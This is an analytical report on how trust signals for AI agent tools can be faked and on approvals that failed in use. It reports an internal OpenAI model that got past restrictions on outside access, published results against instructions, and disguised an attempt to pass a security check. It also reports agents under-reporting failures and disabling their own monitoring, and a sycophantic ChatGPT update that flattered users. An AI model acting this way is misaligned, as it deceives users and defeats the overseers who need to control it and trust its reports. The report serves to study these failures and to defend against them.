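ClawHub is a marketplace for skills used by OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. According to *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, skills with more downloads appear higher in ClawHub's search results. Silverfort's researchers found a flaw that let them inflate the download count. VPN Central's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts* reports that their test skill reached first place in its category and ran about 3,900 times in six days, including at several public companies. OpenClaw agents also search the marketplace themselves, so a false count can influence an installation that no person has considered.

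In a similar demonstration, a researcher named O'Reilly told The Stack that he had raised the download count of a planted skill to more than 4,000. It became the most downloaded skill on the site. False downloads like these also attract real ones, so the count will still be inflated after a marketplace deletes the false ones.

Criminals have used the same kind of deception. Li and colleagues cite the security company Mitiga, which saw automated accounts download malicious skills in bulk and leave positive reviews. They also cite a report by another company, Authmind, on a campaign involving at least 1,184 skills, in which one malicious skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it. This evidence is second-hand, and it shows that the manipulation happened, but not how common it is.

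Popular skills looked much safer in a scan by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk. They found a critical problem, such as malicious code or a suspicious download, in 13.4% of the 3,984 skills they had collected from ClawHub, but none in the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh.

Both findings can be true. The scan covered a different marketplace from the demonstrations, and it compared the most popular skills on one site with every skill on the other. Popularity may also be a reasonable guide to safety as long as nobody manipulates it. Suppose 99 of the top 100 skills are safe and an attacker pushes a malicious one into first place. Only 1% of the list is malicious, but that skill may get a large share of the installations, so the number of malicious skills is a poor measure of harm when the attacker chooses the position.

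The scan also had limits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assumed the 100 popular skills were legitimate when they calculated the false-alarm rate, so a well-hidden malicious skill among them would have counted as a success for the scanner. They measured the scanner's detection rate on 76 confirmed malicious skills, but the scanner had helped them find those skills. They warn users not to rely on popularity, since they had seen malicious skills with large download counts.

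A better test of popularity would compare skills within one marketplace. In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to audit ClawHub's 2,500 most downloaded skills. The agents flagged 30.4% as needing review. That share stayed between roughly 20% and 35% across download ranks, so within this group, a skill's rank did not predict whether it would pass.

Guo and colleagues also report that over 90% of the skills failed a rigorous audit, but that figure includes the 59.8% that the system approved with minor findings. The 30.4% figure also depends on which model does the audit. When eight models audited the same 20 skills, one flagged 45% and two flagged 5%. The flat pattern is more useful than the percentage because the same model audited all 2,500 skills. The audit did not cover skills outside the top 2,500, which could be worse.

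### Good records on easier tasks

A supplier can mislead the company even if all its reports are true. Suppose the date tool has a perfect record on American invoices but has never read a British one. If the company lets that record raise the tool's score for British invoices, it will trust the tool with work the tool can't do.

Xia and Wang study this risk in systems that assign tasks to agents. Such a system may have only a few results for each agent on each skill, so it borrows evidence from related skills. Its estimate of an agent's ability is a weighted average:

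estimate = sum of (weight × attempts × average score) / sum of (weight × attempts).

Results on the skill being estimated have a weight of 1, and results on a related skill might have a weight of 0.1. Suppose an agent averages 0.5 over four attempts at phone tasks and 0.9 over 20 attempts at note-taking tasks. Its estimate for phone tasks is (4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.9) / (4 + 0.1 × 20), or about 0.63. With no phone attempts, the estimate is (0.1 × 20 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 20) = 0.9. The weight of 0.1 was supposed to make the note-taking results count for less, but it cancels out when there are no other results. The number of attempts also cancels out, so a single note-taking score of 0.9 would give the same estimate as 20 attempts averaging 0.9.

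Xia and Wang tested the consequences using the published results of 14 real agents on tasks in simulated apps. They added a hypothetical agent with a perfect record on note-taking and no ability at phone tasks. The system then gave it the phone tasks, and the gap in ability between the chosen agent and the best available one rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Only one of the four defences tested reduced the gap to 0. It prohibited borrowing evidence for any agent that had never attempted the target skill. Capping the borrowed evidence made no difference. Neither did borrowing only between skills on which the same agents tended to do well, because note-taking and phone results were correlated among the honest agents. A detector correctly identified the attacker, but the system did not act on the warning.

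An attacker can still get around this rule with a failed attempt, but the failure then counts against the attacker. After one failed attempt, the attacker needed 64 perfect results on the easier skill to get the phone tasks, and after two or more, even 64 were not enough. Xia and Wang claim only that the defence limits the attack.

The rule also affects honest newcomers, since an agent that is good at note-taking and would be good at phone tasks has the same record as the attacker. Xia and Wang measured the rule's effect on attackers but not on these agents. A system that always chooses the agent with the highest score may never give newcomers the first chance they need. In separate simulations, borrowing reduced the average gap from 0.176 to 0.107 when each agent had a single result per skill. The rule keeps that benefit because it applies only to agents with no results on the target skill.

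The invoice company could give every new tool a few checked calls on each kind of invoice it claims to read. At 20 calls per kind, a tool that claims to read five kinds would need 100. That is a burden for a small supplier and for whoever checks the answers, but the company could run the calls on copies of old invoices. As argued earlier, clean calls on American invoices give some confidence about British ones, provided nobody selected the calls to mislead. When suppliers compete for traffic, the company should require at least some British results.

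In these experiments, a program checks every result and the attacker's good record is genuine, so better verification of each outcome would not have stopped the attack. The company also has to decide which outcomes are relevant.

### Ratings based on payments

Requiring people to spend money before their opinion counts is another way to limit false identities. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) build ratings from payments that agents have already made for online services. They work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used for most of these payments. Their data cover 66 million payments over 157 days in 2026, totaling $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent.

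If a ranking only counted payments, a supplier could inflate its position by paying itself through accounts it controls, losing only the transaction fees. Anduin instead starts from services the buyer already pays. Suppose the invoice company pays a translation service, and another firm pays both that service and a tool for reading dates. The date tool gets some credit in the invoice company's ranking because the two firms share a supplier. A firm that shares no supplier with the invoice company has no influence on this ranking, however much it pays.

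To create false credit, an attacker's accounts must pay services that the invoice company already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's score can't exceed the total of these payments, no matter how many accounts it opens. This is consistent with Cheng and Friedman's proof because Anduin treats participants differently, giving each buyer's existing suppliers a special status in that buyer's ranking.

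The researchers tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later paid an established provider for the first time. The strongest version gave the top rank to the provider the buyer chose in 22.8% of cases. A common method did about the same, at 23.2%, by counting how many buyers with a shared supplier had paid each candidate. The researchers then added an imaginary provider, with as many false buyers as it needed, and calculated the lowest cost of raising its rank for all 813 buyers.

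| Position the attacker wants | Counting buyers with a shared supplier | Anduin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $358 | $8,259 | 23 |
| Top 5 | $138 | $1,661 | 12 |
| Top 10 | $100 | $1,145 | 11 |
| Top 25 | $50 | $554 | 11 |

The claimed 23-fold improvement applies only to first place. If agents look at several candidates before choosing, an 11-fold or 12-fold improvement is a better guide. The dollar amounts are also small. Reaching first place for the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612 in 90 days, would cost $291. Fraud could still be profitable if that buyer then sent the attacker a few per cent of its usual spending.

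The cost may be even lower for an attacker that wants the services it has to pay for. Ramji and colleagues count everything the attacker spends on these services as lost. They also assume that the attacker doesn't already control a service the buyer uses, so their analysis doesn't cover a provider that works honestly until it becomes a trusted supplier and then helps its associates.

Payments are a limited measure of quality. Buyers often pay before they know whether the answer is right. The test checked whether the ratings predicted the next purchase, not whether that purchase was a good one. The date tool would keep its rank even if it returned wrong dates without warning. A new provider also has no rating until at least one buyer with a shared supplier pays it, so newcomers have the same problem getting a first chance.

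### Agents that write their own records

The agent using a tool can also distort the record, even if no supplier or rival interferes, because it may write the log, decide which errors to mention, and declare the task finished. If the company judges tools by these reports, an agent that blames the date tool for its own mistakes can get a sound tool demoted. The agent also supplies evidence for its own promotion if the company uses the reports to judge the agent.

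An agent can distort usage signals without intending to deceive. It may catch an error, continue with a guess and report success because its instructions reward finished tasks. This affects the correction loop in the same way as a deliberate lie. Xia and Wang cite a 2026 study by Prakash in which choosing agents by their self-reported quality gave worse results than choosing at random.

Under-reporting can make a worse agent look better. Suppose one version of an agent fails on 10% of tasks and reports 40% of those failures, so the company sees a failure rate of 4%. The next version fails on 15% but reports only 20% of its failures, so the company sees 3%. A rule that compares reported rates would approve the new version.

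As with silent failures, checking a random sample of reported successes would reveal the problem. About 6% of the first version's reported successes are false, compared with about 12% of the second version's. The company would need to check about 47 from the first version to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false success, and fewer from the second. It would need to check several hundred from each to compare the two rates reliably. The person or program checking must look at the result itself, such as the date on the invoice, because the agent's description of its work may repeat the original error.

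The company can also keep a record that doesn't depend on the agent. The gateway that enforces permissions in AWS's design could also log each call, error and retry. The agent then couldn't leave out a failed call, though it could still misjudge whether the answer was right. The agent must also be unable to change the log or its settings. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents weakening the monitoring meant to oversee them. A company should therefore treat a gap in the log as a reason to reduce an agent's permissions until someone has explained it. If the company instead counts missing records as an absence of failures, agents will look safer when they log less.

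### What it costs to alter each signal

A signal is easier to trust when few people can alter it and each false entry is expensive. The table compares the signals on both points, using measured costs where they exist.

| Signal | Who can alter it | Cost of a false impression |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Anyone, if the marketplace does not check for false entries | Close to nothing in the ClawHub demonstrations |
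| Open ratings | Anyone with an account | Median of 0.3 to 5.5 cents per rating in the ERC-8004 registry |
| Agent's own report | The agent being judged | Nothing, unless someone checks |
| Payments in general | Anyone who can pay themselves | Transaction fees |
| Payments linked to a buyer's suppliers | Anyone willing to pay those suppliers | $554 to $8,259 for all 813 buyers in the Anduin simulation |
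| Checked results on a related task | An agent that can do the related task | One good result, if borrowing has no limits |
| Checked results on the same task | Someone who controls the check or knows which cases it will use | The work itself, or access to the check |
| Reverts and fixes inside a company | Staff or agents who can change the code | Little money, but the change leaves a named record |

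A signal can be wrong even if nobody has manipulated it. Sincere user ratings, for example, have misled a company about a launch. Checked results on the same task are the hardest signals to fake but also the scarcest, so if the invoice company ignored every report it couldn't verify, it would take longer to act on a defective tool.

The company can use easily produced signals, such as complaints, to decide which tools to check, and then decide what to do based on evidence that takes more work to produce. If an unknown account complains about the date tool, a clerk can compare ten of its recent answers with the original invoices, including some British ones. A false complaint then takes up a few minutes of the clerk's time, whereas with automatic demotion the supplier would have lost its traffic. If a tool makes payments, the company may prefer to pause it during the check. After the check,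 the company should record who complained and whether the complaint was true, so that a rival can't keep a sound tool out of use by complaining every week.

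## Three documented cases of approvals that failed in use

Evidence can mislead a reviewer even when nobody has falsified it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its chatbot ChatGPT partly because the users who tried it liked it, and had to withdraw it within days. About a year later, the company paused an internal model after it got around the limits on its working environment, although its evaluations had given no reason to expect this. In a third case, an automated release gate passed software for two weeks without running some of its checks.

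Reports of single cases can show how an approval went wrong and, if they give dates, how long the correction took, but not how often approvals go wrong, because nobody has counted the approvals that held up or the failures that went unreported. OpenAI supplied much of the evidence about its own two cases. Readers can partly check its account of the ChatGPT update against *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), for which the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The account of the internal model's behaviour comes from OpenAI alone.

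### A ChatGPT update that users liked

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The April update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

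The gate had several parts. Automated evaluations measured skills such as mathematics and coding, along with personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt to use. A small number of users received the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the product.

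Nearly all the results were favourable. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The exception was the testing by hand, and accounts differ on whether it produced a specific warning about sycophancy. OpenAI says that some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. According to the employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and opened an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. But the release process did not measure sycophancy, so the testers had no figure to set against the favourable ones, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

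| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update to all users |
| Friday 25 April | The release finishes, and users soon complain of absurd flattery |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides that the update is unacceptable and, late that night, changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

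OpenAI reached a decision two days after full release, which is fast, and changing the instructions gave users some relief before the slower rollback. At ChatGPT's scale, though, the delay term in the earlier harm formula matters far more than the number of failures needed for a decision. OpenAI went from a small test to all its users in about a day. If it had held the release at 5% of users over the weekend, the update would have reached at most about 25 million weekly users, probably still enough for the complaints to appear.

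### Why more ratings would not have helped

User approval contributed to the error both in training and in the gate. OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This change and others had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

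The A/B test then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well in a test that measures approval, so the test was a poor check on the training.

A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in releasing the flattering version. Suppose 55% of users prefer it. A test with 1,000 comparisons would put the figure between about 52% and 58%, and one with 100,000 would put it between 54.7% and 55.3%. Both ranges favour release. More data reduce random error, but not the difference between what users like and what is good for them. The sequential tests described earlier would also have failed if OpenAI had set them to detect a fall in ratings.

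Users exposed the fault by complaining publicly about particular answers. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. A complaint that includes the answer lets other people judge it, whereas a rating shows only whether someone liked it. A few such complaints can justify an investigation even when average ratings are high.

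In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who tire of flattery, but not with those who come to depend on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. Either way, a company can't assume that users who keep coming back are doing well.

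### A rollback to a version with the same fault

OpenAI corrected the April update within days by restoring a version from late March, but that version was also sycophantic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Correcting the wider problem took until August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate users.

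Signs of that problem had appeared before the update. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress, so it didn't see how widespread such conversations were.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The newspaper does not tie these cases to the four days in April, so they do not measure the harm the update caused. They do show how serious such harm can be, and a rollback does not undo it.

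After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI also said that problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts could now block a release, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was staff judgement. For some updates, it planned an earlier trial with volunteers who would comment directly. Their comments should be more like the complaints than like the ratings.

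Testers with more power to block releases may block good updates, and it is hard to measure how often this happens. OpenAI hasn't reported how often its testers were uneasy about updates that turned out well, so one correct warning doesn't show how reliable they are. If their unease now stops releases, the selective labels problem returns. The volunteer trials could help if OpenAI sometimes used them for updates its testers disliked.

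### An internal model that worked around its limits

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on a problem for very long periods without help. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's existing evaluations did not capture how it would behave on long tasks. The company let a limited group use the model internally and monitored it.

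Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one exercise, it had to find a faster way to train a small language model and report the result only on OpenAI's internal messaging system. The public benchmark's instructions were to submit results to a public website, and the model followed those instead. After about an hour, it found a way past the restrictions on outside access and published its result.

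In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt so that it would pass. It told the user what it was doing. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would have approved the outcome. A gate that checks actions one at a time can therefore approve every step. Short evaluations have a similar weakness, since a test that ends after ten minutes can't show what a model will do after an hour of failed attempts.

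OpenAI paused access, but it has not said when the incidents occurred or how long the pause lasted. By the time of its report on 20 July 2026, limited access had been back for several weeks. This establishes the order of events, but not how long OpenAI took to detect the incidents.

The company quickly withdrew the unauthorised submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries on the benchmark cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same task. The published result was a useful training method, so the harm was probably slight. But withdrawal would have been just as ineffective if the model had published customer records, so the safeguard has to work before publication, as with Lonkar's irreversible actions.

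### Turning incidents into tests

OpenAI used the failures to write new evaluations, much as the invoice company added British invoices to its tests. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor reviews the whole run instead of single actions, and can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Users can also inspect long runs more easily.

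OpenAI says better results on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures. It tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and rerunning the model with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. The reconstructions were imperfect, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour.

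A monitor built in response to known incidents should do well on them but may fail on new ones, as agent-made tools did in Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's experiment. A harder test would be to build the monitor without some of the incidents and see whether it catches those, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

The severity ratings also depend on how the company treats near misses. In one incident that the safeguards missed, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out and did nothing. A low rating may be fair if the machine held nothing important. But a company that rates incidents only by the damage done will underrate incidents where luck prevented damage.

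OpenAI has seen no serious circumvention since restoring limited access. It doesn't say how many sessions this covers, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from this. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and the company has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### Whether patching each failure is enough

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything a model will do, because test conditions never perfectly match real use. It therefore uses iterative deployment. The company starts with limited, monitored access, pauses if a problem appears, turns the problem into tests and safeguards, and widens access only after trying them out. The case gives this approach some support, because before the model reached the public, internal use exposed behaviour that the evaluations had missed.

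Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and describing the incidents candidly. But he objected that the company had restored access without solving the central problem, which is that the model puts finishing its task ahead of its instructions and the user's evident wishes. He doubts that forgotten instructions explain much of this. He thinks iterative deployment can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but is dangerous if they only patch one failure after another, because more capable models will find routes that the patches don't cover.

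How often the model tries to get around its limits would be useful evidence in this dispute. Suppose one model makes ten such attempts per 1,000 sessions and the monitor catches 90% of them, so one gets through. Its successor makes 30 attempts per 1,000 sessions, and a better monitor catches 97%, so 0.9 get through. A company that counted only the attempts that succeeded would see a slight improvement, even though the new model tried three times as often. This is another form of masking, because the monitor hides a change in the model's behavior.

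OpenAI reports that the monitor caught more unwanted actions in the recreated situations, but does not report how often the model attempted them before and after its extra training. The training may well have reduced the attempts, so calling the whole response patching would be unfair. Even a lower count would need careful interpretation, because a later model might not announce its workaround, which made this model's workaround easy to identify in the private-solutions task. Mowshowitz warns that continuing to train a model after such incidents could teach it to hide its misbehaviour.

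The day after the report, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), this happened during an evaluation for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. The breach therefore shows that protecting one setting is not enough if the same company runs capable models in another with weaker protection, not that the new monitor for internal use had failed.

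In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and announced new safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it told reporters that these were not a direct reaction to the breach. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explained how the company combines fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial audits, and acknowledged that each method falls short in some respects.

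OpenAI still largely decides which incidents the public hears about. In September 2026, it published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. As with reverts, closer monitoring produces more reports, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how often models misbehave. Outside assessors may make future accounts easier to check. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company.

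### A release gate that counted only the checks that ran

A gate can also be wrong because it has stopped checking. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automated gate for software that searches stored sensor readings for specified conditions. The software was not an AI agent, but a gate for agents' tools could have the same fault.

On the recorded run, the gate finished in 48 seconds and reported a pass. It ran neither of its two checks for false alarms and only six of its eight checks for consistency. One of the databases was not ready, so every check that needed it stopped with an error. The gate marked those checks as unavailable, left them out, and found no violations among the remaining results.

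The gate's mistake was to treat "no violations counted" as "no violations". Suppose *N* checks should run, *n* of them do, and those reveal *v* violations. The true number of violations is then somewhere between

*v* and *v* + (*N* − *n*),

because any of the missing checks might have found one. For the false-alarm checks, *N* was 2 and both *n* and *v* were 0, so there could have been anywhere from zero to two violations. The gate reported a pass as if the answer had to be zero.

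Another rule in the gate had the same flaw in a different form. It checked whether all the available results were consistent, and blocked the release only if the answer was "false". If there were no results, the rule returned a value meaning "no answer", so the release could proceed. The invoice company's gate would also let a release proceed if it lost access to its sample invoices, because every test of the date tool would crash and none would count as a failure.

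Each part of the system behaved fairly reasonably. The setup program reported the missing database as a warning and carried on, and the gate correctly marked the affected checks as unavailable. But nothing compared the number of checks that ran with the number expected. The short running time was a clue that the gate had skipped work, but a quick pass also looks like a sign of health.

The fault lasted about two weeks, during which builds (new versions of the software) kept passing. Jeon describes no harm to users from those builds, which may all have been sound. Evidence from use is slow to expose this kind of fault because, if developers submit only sound software, a gate that checks nothing produces the same results in use as a perfect one. A company can find the fault sooner by regularly submitting an item it knows is defective and checking that the gate rejects it. It can then run the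 missing checks on old versions, but people may already have acted on the false passes.

The repair gave the gate a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks a release. The gate now calculates the expected number of checks from their definitions, so the number rises when someone adds a check. It prints this number beside the number of checks that ran. The consistency rule passes only if the answer is definitely "true". Six of the 11 tests written for the repaired rules failed on the old code, each because the old code had passed a run with nothing to check.

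The next build failed because, as before, only six of the eight consistency checks had run. It passed once the team had fixed the underlying gaps. A gate like this will sometimes block sound software because a database was slow to start, and staff who see many such failures may be tempted to override it. The automated release system applied the strict rule, but developers working offline did not have to.

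The repaired gate's new count shows only whether a check ran, so the gate could still miss a detector that ran but failed to find what it should. Separate work on the same system found a detector that cleared its threshold by only 0.000177 percentage points. If it had fallen just below, the gate would still have passed the build, because the verdict did not include that detector's result.

A company can make the same counting mistake when it monitors tools after approval. Suppose a tool handles 300 calls, but a logging fault leaves the company with outcomes for only 60, all successes. If the company counts all 300 as successes, it will put the failure rate below 1%, as in the earlier example. The 60 known outcomes support an upper limit of about 5%, and even that assumes the other 240 calls were no more likely to fail than these 60.

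Jeon later found eight other cases in which someone took a description of a system as proof of its actual state. These cases don't show how common the problem is, because Jeon was looking for it and did not count the systems without it. Jeon also kept the gate's owner anonymous, so readers can't inspect the original system.

Knowing about the problem did not prevent it. Jeon counted 11 recurrences during the work on the paper, all in things built to prevent such errors. One was in a program meant to check files for identifying details, which reported a pass after skipping every file. Jeon had read the code several times without noticing the fault and found it only by running the program.
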